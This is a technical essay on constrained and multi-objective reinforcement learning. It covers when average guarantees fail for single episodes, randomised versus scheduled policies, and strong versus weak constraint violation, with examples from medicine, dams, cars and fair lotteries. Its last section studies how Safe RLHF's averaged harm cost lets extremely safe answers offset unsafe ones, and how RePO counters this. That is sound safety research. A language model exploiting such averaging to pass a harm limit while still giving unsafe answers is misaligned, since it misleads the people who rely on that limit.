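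The problems are deliberately simple, so they show that the loss can occur but not how large it usually is. In the first two, a policy that visits each state equally often in every episode also does so on average, so it is optimal for infinitely many episodes too. The standard criterion rates it and the random policy equally, and the optimisation method happened to produce the random one. Breaking such ties in favour of more consistent episodes would avoid the loss without lowering the utility of expected returns.

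Mutti and colleagues list problems with linear constraints among those where the number of episodes makes no difference, because they apply the constraint to the expected value whatever n is. If the trader's 88% threshold applied to the actual results of 100 missions, the number of missions would matter a great deal.

### Longer episodes do not replace more episodes

Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025) show in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* that, when episodes last forever, the difference between finitely and infinitely many episodes remains with discounting and disappears only sometimes for long-run averages. Mutti and colleagues had suggested in 2022 that the difference "fades away" in such episodes. Santos and colleagues credit Derman with pointing out in 1970 that, for long-run averages, optimising what happens in a run differs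 from optimising its expected value.

In the main example, the agent chooses once between two states and then stays in the chosen state forever. Its score is the sum of the squared shares of discounted time in the three states, including the starting state. Lower is better, so the agent should divide its time evenly between the two states it can choose. If it chooses by coin toss at γ = 0.9, the expected shares are (0.1, 0.45, 0.45), which score 0.415. But every episode has shares of (0.1, 0.9, 0) or (0.1, 0, 0.9), which score 0.82. The shares do not even out over time, because the agent never leaves the state it chose.

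Santos and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the gap. If the function to be minimised is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards by at least some amount c everywhere, the gap after K episodes is at least

(c/2K) × (the sum of the variances of the shares in one episode).

In the example, c is 2 and the variances add up to 0.405, so the bound is 0.405/K. When K = 1, this equals the difference between 0.82 and 0.415.

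This gap shrinks as 1/K, whereas the mixture's error in the three-action problem shrank as 1/√n. The rates differ because the minimum has a kink where the two objectives are equal, so its loss is proportional to the imbalance. A smooth function's loss is roughly proportional to the square of a small imbalance. Under the geometric mean, the even mixture scores about 15 − 7.5/n, which is 14.9 after 100 episodes, compared with 13.8 under the minimum.

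Discounting limits how much the rewards average out, even in an endless episode, because the early steps carry most of the weight. When the agent tosses a coin at every step of the three-action problem, the standard deviation of each return is √((1 − γ)/(1 + γ)) times its mean. This is 23% of the mean at γ = 0.9, 7% at γ = 0.99 and 2% at γ = 0.999. For the mixture, it is 100% at every discount factor.

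Santos and colleagues prove that the gap disappears for long-run averages under Ross's assumption that every fixed policy settles into a single set of states. The average over one endless run then equals the expected average with probability 1. If a policy can end up in different sets of states, as in the example with one choice, a gap can remain however long the run.

The theorem covers only policies that use the same action probabilities at every step. The even mixture is not one of them, so its gap remains even though the three-action problem satisfies the assumption.

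In simulations, Santos and colleagues added a little noise to three problems so that the agent could move from any state to any other. The gap then disappeared for long-run averages in all three, but not with discounting. Even for long-run averages, closing the gap may require very long runs in practice. If noise moves the agent out of a state only once in 1,000 steps, the share of time it spends in each state will not settle until it has taken many thousands of steps.

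### The best policy for a single episode

If an agent will run only one episode, it can maximise the expected per-episode utility directly. Mutti and colleagues prove that some deterministic policy with memory is always optimal for this objective. They treat the entire history so far as the state and give a single reward at the end, equal to the utility of the completed episode. This is an ordinary single-objective problem, so it has a deterministic optimal policy.

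Mutti and colleagues also state that the best policy without memory generally has to randomise, and that this lowers its performance. The claim is false for the policies they consider, which can depend on the time step. An episode contains only one decision at each time step. If the agent randomises in some state at that step, its expected utility is a weighted average of what it would get from each action, so always taking the best action is at least as good. Such a policy may still do worse than one with memory, because it has less information rather than because of randomness. The claim can be true if the policy must use the same probabilities at every step. In the three-action problem, a coin toss at every step scores 12.2, which is better than any fixed policy but worse than a schedule that scores 15.

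Using the whole history as the state is difficult because there are so many histories. With three actions and 20 steps, there are already about 3.5 billion sequences of actions. In *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*, Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025) prove that the problem is NP-hard even for smooth convex functions. Their proof uses subset-sum, the problem of deciding whether some of a given set of numbers add up to a target. The agent includes or excludes each number in turn and tries to minimise the squared distance between its total and the target. This distance can be zero only if a suitable subset exists.

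The same problem is easy if only the expected total matters. For example, no subset of 3, 5 and 8 adds up to a target of 10, but an agent that includes each number with probability 10/16 has an expected total of 10.

Santos and colleagues therefore look for good policies rather than perfect ones. Their planner keeps a running discounted count of how often it has taken each action in each state. Before every step, it simulates many possible continuations and chooses the action with the best simulated results. They compared it with the best policy for infinitely many episodes in nine combinations of task and environment at γ = 0.9, with ten runs of each. The planner did better in eight and about equally well in the ninth.

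In one of the nine tasks, the agent tries to keep the largest of three costs low, which closely resembles maximising the minimum. In a single episode, the largest cost averaged 1.07 with the planner, 1.17 with the policy for infinitely many episodes, which is optimised for expected costs, and 1.23 with random actions. That policy's average was therefore closer to the average for random actions than to the planner's. The planner needs a simulator of the environment, and its table of counts may become impractically large in problems with many states and actions.

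## Does the guarantee still hold once the policy has been drawn?

The trader's best mixture succeeds in 88% of missions on average, but the trader knows before each launch which plan was drawn. Four times out of five it is TI, which succeeds only 85% of the time. The guarantee still holds on average across missions, but when TI is drawn, the trader knows before the ship leaves that this mission's chance of success is below the guaranteed level.

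This happens whenever a mixture only just meets a requirement. The base policies then average exactly the required level, so unless they all equal it, at least one falls short. A trader who wants every drawn plan to meet the requirement can mix only plans that meet it on their own. Mixing then saves no time, because a mixture's average time cannot be lower than that of its fastest plan. In Space Traders, the fastest plan that meets the requirement is DI, at 14.5 units. Mixing saves 3.3 units only by sometimes flying missions whose chance of success is too low.

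The size of the shortfall depends on when the agent randomises. Suppose the agent in the stay-or-leave problem needs an expected return of at least 5 on the first objective. If it tosses a coin at the start, its expected return after the toss is either 10 or 0. If it stays six times and randomises only at the seventh step, its expected return after the draw is either 5.22 or 4.69. Both policies have the value vector (5, 5), but the worst shortfall is 5 with the initial coin toss and 0.31 with the later draw.

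### When chance picks the branch

An agent can lose the conditional guarantee without randomising at all. The earlier planning example, from Bryce, Cushing and Kambhampati, in *Model-Lite Planning*, has a rare branch (probability 0.2) and a common one (0.8), and allows four deterministic plans:

| Rare branch | Common branch | Expected cost | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| expensive | expensive | 35 | 0.8 |
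| cheap | expensive | 27 | 0.7 |
| expensive | free | 11 | 0.2 |
| cheap | free | 3 | 0.1 |

With a required success rate of 0.6, the plan that costs 27 is the cheapest of these, although it succeeds only half the time in the rare branch. The common branch meets the requirement on its own, since it contributes 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. If the agent could give up at no cost in the rare branch, the plan would cost 25 and still meet the requirement, even though the agent would have no chance of success in that branch.

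Randomising reduces the expected cost further. The agent can take the cheap option in the rare branch, and in the common branch choose the expensive option with probability 5/6 and the free one with probability 1/6. It then succeeds with probability 0.6 at an expected cost of 23. But whenever it draws the free option, it knows it will fail.

Bryce and colleagues designed their planner for people who may change their minds during execution. It keeps several options open in each branch, so someone who reaches the common branch can decide then whether to pay 30 or give up. If the original 0.6 requirement still matters, deciding later can violate it or raise the average cost. An agent that always gives up in the common branch succeeds at most 20% of the time overall, and one that applies the requirement again in the rare branch pays 35 on average instead of 27.

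### Haviv's example

Re-planning can also break the average guarantee itself, as an example from Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows. The agent starts in state x, and chance sends it either to chain 1, a group of states that it can never leave, or to state y. In y it chooses action a, which leads to chain 2, or action b, which leads to chain 3. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, give these numbers:

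| Chain | How the agent gets there | Reward per step | Share of time in bad states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | by chance, with probability 0.5 | $0 | 20% |
| 2 | action a in y | $10 | 5% |
| 3 | action b in y | $20 | 10% |

The expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5%. With action a it is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5% = 12.5%, and with action b it is 15%. Choosing b even occasionally would push the share above the limit, so always choosing a is the only optimal policy.

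But an agent that started in y would choose b, which earns twice as much and keeps the share at 10%. This violates Bellman's principle of optimality, which requires an optimal policy to remain optimal from every state it can reach. If the agent re-plans in y as though it had started there, the average over all episodes rises to 15%.

Chong and colleagues reply that the limit should change along the way. Half of all episodes end in chain 1 and use up 10 of the 12.5 percentage points. The limit in y is therefore

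(12.5% − 0.5 × 20%)/0.5 = 5%,

and only action a meets it. They prove that a policy that satisfies the usual optimality conditions at the start is also optimal at every state it can reach, as long as the limit there takes account of the other branches.

The limit changes, but the price of exceeding it stays the same. Action b earns $10 more per step than a and adds 0.05 visits to bad states per step, so a is at least as good at any price of $200 or more per visit. An agent that keeps using a price in this range, instead of the original limit, has no reason to switch to b.

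The same calculation applies to the trader if we treat the draw as the first random event. After drawing TI, the trader needs a success rate of only (0.88 − 0.2 × 1)/0.8 = 0.85. After drawing II, the requirement is (0.88 − 0.8 × 0.85)/0.2 = 1. Each plan exactly meets its requirement. A trader who keeps to the 88% threshold after the draw has a reason to change plans, but one who still values each success at 90 units of time does not, because the two plans are equally good at that rate.

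Chong and colleagues doubt that this would satisfy Haviv. Once the agent is in y, it knows that it will never enter chain 1, yet the bad states in chain 1 are the only reason to reject b. The adjusted limit can also become far too loose in states that the agent rarely reaches. If the agent entered chain 1 with probability 0.9 and spent 10% of its time there in bad states, the limit in y would be (12.5% − 9%)/0.1 = 35%.

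They advise constraining only what the decision-maker can control. The agent cannot control chain 1, so following this advice would mean applying the 12.5% limit only from y onwards and choosing b. Haviv instead recommends constraining each individual run. The advice about control does not settle the trader's case, because the trader chose to make the draw.

### Drawing again

An agent that picks its policy at random may also be tempted to draw again once it sees the result. In the three-action problem, with utility equal to the minimum expected return, tossing a coin between always a₁ and always a₂ scores 15, while always a₁ scores 0. If the coin selects always a₁, the same comparison seems to favour another toss. Either result of that toss also scores 0, so an agent that reasons this way keeps tossing and never starts following a policy, and if each toss carries a small fee, it pays that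 fee every time.

Even one extra draw changes the odds. If the trader redraws once after getting TI, the probability of II rises from 0.2 to 0.36, the success rate is 90.4%, and the average time rises from 11.2 units to 13.4. A trader who keeps drawing until II comes up always takes 22 units. If the trader instead redraws once after getting II, to save time, the probability of II falls to 0.04 and the success rate to 85.6%, which breaks the constraint.

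*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) defends accepting the first draw. In its example, a mother has one treat and two children. She does not mind which child gets it, but she prefers tossing a coin to giving it to either child directly. The child who loses the toss points out that the mother still prefers a coin toss to giving the treat to the other child, and asks her to toss again. She refuses because that child has already had a fair chance.

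The argument for a second toss assumes that only what can still happen should matter. Gul and Lantto's *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) quotes Machina's reply that this assumption is "essentially a dynamic version" of separability, which such decision-makers already reject. Separability means that the value of one possible outcome does not depend on what else could have happened. The utility of expected returns is not separable, since the agent in the three-action problem accepts a return of (30, 0) only because (0, 30) was equally likely.

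Gul and Lantto find the reply compelling but do not accept every preference it would allow. Under their weaker assumptions, consistent choice over time still implies "betweenness", which means that a mixture of two equally good options is exactly as good as either. Betweenness rules out both the mother's preference for a coin toss and the gain from mixing the policies "always a₁" and "always a₂".

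The dispute continues. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends every axiom of expected utility theory by showing how people who violate any of them can end up paying for nothing. It also argues against "resolute choice", which means sticking to a plan one would no longer choose. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that such losses do not prove irrationality if the person values the prospect itself, as the mother seems to value a fair chance. A trader with many missions has a simpler reason to accept TI, since the II missions that make up for it really take place.

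### Re-planning after every step

An agent in the three-action problem can also reconsider its policy after each step. The result depends on whether it counts the rewards it has already received.

Suppose the coin selects always a₁, and the agent earns (3, 0) on its first step. If it counts this reward, it needs another 12 on the first objective and 15 on the second to reach (15, 15). This is still possible because the remaining steps are worth 27 in total, so the agent abandons always a₁, which would end at (30, 0). It could switch as late as after six steps, when it would have 14.06 on the first objective. After seven steps, (15, 15) is out of reach, because the agent would have 15.65 on the first objective and could get at most 14.35 on the second. An agent that counts its rewards from the start can follow a schedule that returns (15, 15) in every episode, so it does not need the coin.

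An agent that ignores past rewards treats every step as the first. If it draws a new policy each time, it is tossing a coin at every step, which still scores 15 on expected returns. But if it starts a new schedule each time, it can score 0. For example, the greedy schedule for an even split begins with a₁, so an agent that restarts it at every step takes a₁ forever, even though each of its plans is worth 15.

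| What the agent does | Value vector | Utility of expected return | Expected per-episode utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to its first draw | (15, 15) | 15 | 0 |
| Draws again at every step | (15, 15) | 15 | 12.2 |
| Restarts the greedy schedule at every step | (30, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Re-plans and counts past rewards | (15, 15) | 15 | 15 |

Drawing again is harmless here only because no action affects what the agent can do later. In the stay-or-leave problem, drawing again lowers the score from 5 to 0.91.

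Counting past rewards does not help in the examples from Bryce and Haviv. In the first, the agent has incurred the same cost of 1 whichever branch it reaches. In the second, the rewards from the first few steps have no effect on a long-run average. Vamplew and colleagues point out that the rewards so far describe only the branch the agent has followed. To meet an average guarantee, the agent also needs to know what it would have done in the other branches.

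### Violations during learning

A learning algorithm runs many different policies before it settles on one, and some of them may break a constraint. Suppose the expected return on one objective must be at least c, and let Vₖ be the expected return on that objective of the policy used in episode k. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, distinguish two ways to add up the violations over K episodes, which later papers call weak and strong:

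weak violation = (c − V₁) + (c − V₂) + … + (c − V_K)

strong violation = max(0, c − V₁) + max(0, c − V₂) + … + max(0, c − V_K)

If there are several constraints, they use the largest of the sums. An episode that exceeds the requirement cancels one that falls short in the weak version, but not in the strong version.

Suppose a learner, like the multiplier method described earlier, repeatedly uses TI for four missions and then II for one. Each TI mission falls short by 0.03 and each II mission exceeds the requirement by 0.12, so the weak violation is zero after every cycle. The strong violation grows by 0.12 per cycle and reaches 24 after 1,000 missions.

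The same cancellation can hide losses on the main objective. Each II mission takes 10.8 units longer than the best mixture does on average, but each TI mission takes 2.7 units less, which is possible because TI breaks the constraint.

Efroni and colleagues proved that methods based on linear programming keep the strong violation roughly proportional to √K, so the average violation per episode approaches zero. For methods based on multipliers, which usually need less computation, they could bound only the weak violation, and they left open whether such methods could do better.

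Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, found this problem in a small random environment with five states, five actions and five steps. The standard multiplier method kept swinging between safe and unsafe policies, and a higher learning rate made the swings faster but no smaller. A version with an entropy bonus and a similar term for the multiplier settled. The standard method did better than this version on the weak measures but worse on the strong ones.

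The table compares multiplier methods that have strong guarantees. The third column shows what the number of episodes must be multiplied by to halve the bound on the average violation, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Bound on strong violation | Episodes needed to halve the average | Needs a known safe policy | Final policy approaches the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues, 2023 | √K | 4 times | yes | no guarantee |
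| Müller and colleagues, 2024 | K^0.93 | about 20,000 times | no | yes |
| Stradi and colleagues, 2024 | √K | 4 times | no | no guarantee |
| Zuo and colleagues, 2026 | nearly constant | 2 times | no | yes |

The 2023 method, presented in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023), first runs a policy that satisfies the constraints by a margin. For a racing car, this could be a very slow policy that stays well within the track. The learner then explores with an extra penalty for violations, which dampens the swings. The 2024 method does not need such a policy and has a much weaker bound, but it did better in simulations than that bound suggests.

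*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) recovers the √K rate by setting each multiplier to one large value when the current policy appears to violate the constraint, and to zero otherwise.

Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, tighten the constraint by a margin that shrinks as the agent learns. The margin has to shrink slowly enough to cover the likely error in each episode, whereas earlier methods only needed margins that offset the violations in total. This extra caution makes the bound on lost reward grow as K^(5/6) instead of √K. Zuo and colleagues have in mind uses such as automated anaesthesia, where a few severe violations may cause irreversible harm.

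A strong bound limits how many episodes can go badly wrong. If the total shortfall is 24, at most 800 episodes can fall short by 0.03 or more, because 24/0.03 = 800. The bound does not make every episode safe. Müller, Alatur and colleagues explain that, without further assumptions, an agent in an unknown environment cannot tell that an action is unsafe before trying it.

### The policy that remains after training

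Once training ends, the user needs a policy to deploy, and the usual approach is to draw one at random from the training policies. Zhou, Wei and Ying (2024) note in *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* that this draw is nearly optimal on average but may be far from optimal in any one episode.

Their method produces a single policy instead. It relies on the fact that N constraints require at most N random decisions. It first finds where these decisions occur, then estimates how often to use each of the resulting deterministic policies, and finally converts the mixture into one policy. In Space Traders, it would have to find that only the outward journey needs a random choice. The guarantee requires the best choices to be clearly better than the alternatives. Zhou and colleagues also prove zero violation during training, but they use the weak measure, which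 lets episodes that satisfy a constraint with room to spare offset episodes that violate it.

*Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) extends guarantees for the final policy to environments with too many states to list, provided they have a suitable structure. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) shows that, with S states, A actions and H steps, about SAH³/ε² episodes are enough to find a policy whose reward is within ε of the best and which violates the constraints by at most ε. Ruling out any violation raises the bound to SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²), where ζ measures how much room the constraints leave. All these guarantees concern expected returns, so a single policy that meets them may still choose at random between a safe and an unsafe course.

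### The same missions, counted differently

The strong violation is based on each policy's expected return, which averages over the policy's own random choices. A trader who uses the rule "draw TI with probability 0.8, otherwise II" has an expected success rate of 0.88 in every mission, so the strong violation is zero. A trader who repeats a cycle of four TI missions and one II mission uses the two plans in the same proportions, but has a strong violation of 24 after 1,000 missions.

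| Policy recorded for each of 1,000 missions | Weak violation | Strong violation |
|---|---|---|
| The rule for drawing a plan | 0 | 0 |
| The plan that the trader drew | about 0 | about 24 |
| The plan in the rotation | 0 | 24 |
| DI every time | −20 | 0 |

The first two rows can describe the same missions. They differ only in whether the record shows the rule or its result. A trader could therefore make a non-compliant rotation compliant by replacing the timetable with a random draw, but this would make the number of TI missions less predictable without making any of them safer.

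The strong violation also does not depend on the order of the missions. Flying TI 800 times in a row and then II 200 times gives the same total as rotating every five missions.

Müller, Alatur and colleagues motivate the strong measure with a vehicle that crashes in one episode and drives too cautiously in the next. The measure records a violation if the vehicle alternates between a reckless policy and a cautious one. But the strong violation is zero if a single policy chooses between the same two ways of driving by coin toss at the start of each episode and the expected number of crashes is within the limit.

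## When is a guarantee that holds only on average acceptable?

Few people would accept a car that tosses a coin to decide whether to drive recklessly, even if it is safe enough on average, but a haulage company may accept a fuel budget that it meets only on average. The difference depends partly on who suffers in a bad episode, whether anything can make up for it, how many episodes there will be, and whether people object to chance itself or to the bad outcome. The last factor affects the choice of policy, because switching policies on a schedule removes the agent's own randomness but may still lead to the bad outcome.

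### When one party receives the average

Suppose the trader in Space Traders pays for all the flying time. Over 100 missions, the best mixture of TI and II saves about 330 units of time compared with DI. The totals are likely to vary by chance far less than that, so the trader has little reason to mind that some missions are slow.

But if each shipment belongs to a different customer, a customer whose shipment disappears gains nothing from the 88 or so that arrive. The trader can solve this by refunding every loss, which again leaves only the trader bearing the losses. This works because money can replace cargo, so it would not work if the ship carried passengers.

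Someone who bears the outcome of every episode also needs enough reserves to survive a run of bad ones, because a bankrupt trader can't fly the later missions that should restore the average. Under the mixture, each mission fails with probability 0.12. If three losses in a row would bankrupt the trader, the chance of bankruptcy within 100 missions is about 14%, compared with 8% for DI and zero for II.

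Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter. If the employer is flexible, the commuter can be late on some days because early days compensate. But if the employer fines every late arrival, each journey has to be on time, so Hayes and colleagues recommend using expected per-episode utility instead of the utility of expected returns.

There is another way to deal with the strict employer. A commuter who arrives 20 minutes early on four days and 30 minutes late on the fifth is 10 minutes early on average, which is no help against a fine. But the commuter could make the number of late days an objective in its own right. With a fine of €10, one late day in five costs €2 a day on average. This is also an average, but early arrivals cannot cancel late ones in it, and money saved on one day can pay a fine on another. So the fault may lie in the quantity that the agent averages. (If the third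 late arrival costs the commuter the job, the average fine is the wrong measure too.)

### When a lottery is fair

When a good cannot be divided, a lottery may be fairer than a fixed rule. Peter Diamond made a well-known version of this argument in 1967, in response to John Harsanyi. Harsanyi had proved in 1955 that if individuals and society all follow expected utility theory, and society respects unanimous preferences, social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities. Diamond objected that such a sum leaves out the value of giving each person a fair chance.

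Suppose Ann and Ben both need the same indivisible good, which is worth 1 to whoever receives it. With equal weights, Harsanyi's sum is the same whether we give the good to Ann or toss a coin. Diamond, like the mother in Machina's example, preferred the coin toss, because it gives Ben a chance. The table adds a third option, available only if the good can be divided after all.

| Option | Average of the two expected utilities | Minimum of the two expected utilities | Expected minimum |
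|---|---|---|---|
| Give the good to Ann | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Give each of them half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If we treat each person as an objective, the third column is the utility of expected returns. It matches Diamond's view, but it also rates the coin toss as highly as sharing. The last column is the expected per-episode utility, which rates sharing highest but rates the coin toss no higher than choosing Ann. Someone who ranks sharing above the coin toss, and the coin toss above choosing Ann, needs both criteria. For example, averaging the last two columns gives 0 for choosing Ann, 0.25 for the coin toss and 0.5 for sharing.

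In *Assessing risky social decisions*, Fleurbaey (2006) responds to Diamond's critique by defending judgments based on final outcomes. One criterion in the paper is the expected value of the "equal-equivalent", the level that would be exactly as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. When only the worst-off person matters, this expected value is the last column of the table. Fleurbaey also examines how to account for fair chances within this approach.

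Diamond's example supports using a lottery when the good cannot be shared. In the three-action problem, a schedule can return (15, 15) in every episode, so fairness is no reason to toss a coin between (30, 0) and (0, 30). Taking turns also works if the same people will compete for the same kind of good again, but it does not work for a kidney.

### Lotteries for scarce resources

*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) argues for lotteries when algorithms allocate jobs, medical resources or welfare benefits. It starts from the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, something a person is owed for reasons of fairness. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to one of them by a fixed rule overrides the other's claim. A lottery gives the loser what Broome calls "surrogate satisfaction", the next best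 thing to receiving the kidney. If the claims differ in strength, Broome proposes a weighted lottery, which gives people with stronger claims a better chance but still gives those with weaker claims some chance.

The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that a weighted lottery can be very unfair, for instance if someone who would otherwise lose only a finger wins a medicine that another person needs to survive. Jain and colleagues adapt the objection to two kidney patients with survival probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. They contrast these patients with two at 0.51 and 0.49, for whom a lottery seems reasonable.

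Suppose each patient's chance of winning is proportional to the probability of survival. The lottery then reduces the expected number of survivors from 0.51 to 0.51² + 0.49² = 0.5002 for the closely matched pair, and from 0.99 to 0.99² + 0.01² = 0.9802 for the other pair. The loss is 0.0098 in both cases, so the average cannot explain why the second lottery seems worse. The reason must be the one draw in a hundred that gives the kidney to someone it will almost certainly not save. Hooker's objection is therefore to the result of the draw, even though the procedure gives everyone a chance.

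Jain and colleagues respond with a partial lottery. People with the strongest claims receive some of the resources outright, and only people near the cut-off enter the draw.

They also argue that predictions are often too uncertain to justify a strict ranking. They tested this on Swiss data from 2003, where the aim was to help people who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year. Choosing the quarter of people with the highest predicted risk was right 63.3% of the time, averaged over three types of model. Allocating half of those places by a lottery near the cut-off lowered this by only 0.8 percentage points. A lottery can therefore reduce accuracy very little, but whether even that small loss is justified depends on the argument about claims, or on a further argument about repeated exclusion.

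That argument applies when many decision-makers use similar algorithms. Suppose 100 equally qualified people apply to four employers, each of which interviews 25. If all four use the same ranking, 75 applicants get no interview. If each employer independently draws names at random, the expected number is 100 × 0.75⁴, or about 32. In one of Jain and colleagues' simulations, with more than two decision-makers, a partial lottery that lowered expected utility by 2% reduced this kind of exclusion by more than 20%.

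Here the lottery is a way to spread outcomes, and a fixed rule could spread them even better. If the four employers coordinated, each could interview a different 25 people and nobody would miss out. So the exclusion argument supports randomising mainly when decision-makers cannot coordinate, like the copies of an agent that must choose left or right without communicating. The argument from claims still applies when there is only one decision-maker and one good.

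Jain and colleagues do not extend their argument to criminal justice. A court has to decide whether the accusation against each defendant is true, and defendants do not compete for a limited number of acquittals. The objection here is to chance itself, so randomising verdicts would be wrong even if it led to the right number of convictions.

This restriction matters for using welfare functions in reinforcement learning. Siddique and colleagues, for example, judge fairness between sea otters and abalones by their expected population densities. If a policy let one species or the other die out, with the odds chosen to make the expected densities equal, the result would count as perfectly balanced. But the aim is to preserve both species, and giving each a fair chance of survival does not achieve that.

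The example of a policy that uses past rewards is easier to defend, because the user who was behind actually receives the compensation. The first user has received 10 and the second nothing, and the agent can now give them (0, 10) or (5, 5). Choosing (0, 10) brings both totals to 10, although (5, 5) seems fairer if only future rewards are considered.

### Medicine, dams, cars and websites

Researchers who doubt that random policies are suitable in practice usually mention one of a few applications. The table applies the four questions to each application.

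| Case | Who bears the bad episode? | Can later episodes make up for it? | How many episodes count? | What is the objection to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a treatment by coin toss | one patient | often not | one, or a few | chance and the outcome |
| Draining a reservoir | a nearby town | no | all, until the first disaster | the outcome |
| Running out of fuel | the passengers | not on that trip | one trip | the outcome |
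| Changing lanes at random | passengers and other drivers | not after a crash | every trip | chance, because it is hard to predict |
| Showing visitors random web pages | the visitor | often | many | chance |

Roijers and colleagues offer no argument for their view that a coin toss may be the wrong way to choose a patient's treatment. They cite Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2010) and Shortreed and colleagues (2011) only as examples of policies that choose treatments. Hayes and colleagues predict that patients would probably object to medicines chosen at random, which is plausible, but they give no evidence for it either.

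Chance is sometimes acceptable in medicine. Clinical trials assign treatments at random, with the patients' consent, when doctors do not know which is better. Jain and colleagues point out that lotteries have decided who received scarce COVID-19 treatments. In both cases, a doctor could give the patient a reason for choosing at random.

Hayes and colleagues do give an argument for a different objection, which Mertens and colleagues raise about patients who are treated only once. This objection applies whether or not the drug is chosen at random. Suppose one drug works well but has severe side effects, and another is mild but often fails. A hospital could give the first drug to odd-numbered patients and the second to even-numbered ones. This schedule involves no chance, yet each patient still gets either a drug with severe side effects or one that often fails. Alternating the drugs within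 one patient's treatment might help, but only if both drugs still work when alternated and the side effects have time to heal.

In the reservoir example, Hayes and colleagues reject any random policy that might open the dam gates and drain all the water, because that would be catastrophic for the nearby town. They recommend a deterministic policy that may change over time, but this does not follow from their reason. A deterministic schedule can also drain the reservoir, on a date known in advance, and a policy that chooses at random between two safe releases never drains it.

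The danger comes from averaging the catastrophe with other outcomes. If draining the reservoir causes damage of 1,000, a 1% chance of it adds 10 to the expected damage, just as a certain loss of 10 would, so the utility of expected returns is the same in both cases. This is true whether the 1% comes from a coin or from the weather, so a fixed rule that keeps the lake nearly full could be just as dangerous in a wet year. To protect the town, the planner has to restrict the outcome itself.

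McMahan asks the reader to imagine "a self-driving car that randomly changes lanes or runs out of fuel". The sentence illustrates two separate problems without arguing for either. The lane changes come from random actions, while running out of fuel comes from limiting only expected fuel use. Suppose a tank holds 50 litres, and the car chooses by coin toss between a route that needs 40 and one that needs 60. Average use is within the limit, but the car runs out of fuel on half of its trips. A fixed route would fail just as often if it needed 40 litres in light traffic and 60 in heavy traffic, with equal odds.

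The haulage company can accept an average limit because it is limiting what it spends on fuel, and money saved on one trip can pay for more fuel on another. An average limit can't keep a car from running out of fuel, because petrol left over from one trip doesn't help a car that has already stopped on another. The same physical quantity can therefore suit an average limit when it is an expense but not when it is a supply that can run out.

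As for changing lanes, McMahan calls deterministic policies "inherently predictable". They are predictable to someone who knows the rule and can observe everything it depends on, but other drivers can usually do neither. Those drivers need to guess the car's next move from what they see, and a schedule that changes lanes at irregular but predetermined times would surprise them as much as a coin toss would.

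The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* makes the most direct objection to randomisation. It describes randomisation as often "too hard to sell", both for autonomous driving and for websites, because choosing at random for each visitor raises questions of accountability, reproducibility and explainability. Pseudorandom numbers can help with reproducibility, since a stored seed lets an engineer reconstruct each draw, but the post treats the other two problems as unsolved. It also leaves open whether the argument as a whole is convincing.

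A schedule would not necessarily solve these problems either. "You saw this page because you were the fifth visitor" is easy to check, but it explains no more about the visitor than "because the random number was 0.83". The organiser of a lottery between people with equal claims cannot explain why a particular person won, but can explain why there was a draw. Accountability seems to depend on having a good reason for the rule and a record of how it was applied. Both are possible with random rules, although a record is easier to keep for a fixed one.

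### A harm limit averaged over prompts

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns from people's preferences and then scores the language model's answers. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a separate cost model that scores harm. An answer counts as safe if its cost is zero or less. Training maximises the average reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model, while keeping the average cost over prompts and answers below a limit.

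In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call the weakness of a limit on average cost "safety compensation". In their example, a model answers one prompt with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model satisfies a limit of zero although one of its two answers is unsafe. Multiplier methods can similarly hide violations during learning, but here the costs that cancel come from answers to different prompts.

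The way cost is scaled makes this worse. In the model Peng and colleagues describe, an answer with cost C has a predicted probability of e^C/(1 + e^C) of being unsafe. A cost of 0 corresponds to 50%, 5 to 99.3%, −5 to 0.7% and −10 to 0.005%. Lowering one answer's cost from −5 to −10 therefore reduces its risk by less than one percentage point. But it allows another answer's cost to rise from 0 to 5 without changing the average, which nearly doubles that answer's risk.

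If the limit applied to the average probability of an unsafe answer, that average would be 49.7% for the model in the example, and making the safe answer even safer would hardly change it. Such a limit still permits unsafe answers, but an extremely safe answer can no longer offset an unsafe one. As with the commuter's late days, part of the problem is the choice of quantity to average.

Peng and colleagues' method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces every negative cost with zero before averaging, so the average in the example becomes 2.5 instead of −2.5. This average serves as a penalty, which can reach zero only if every answer is safe. The weight on the penalty keeps rising, up to a cap, as long as the model gives unsafe answers in training.

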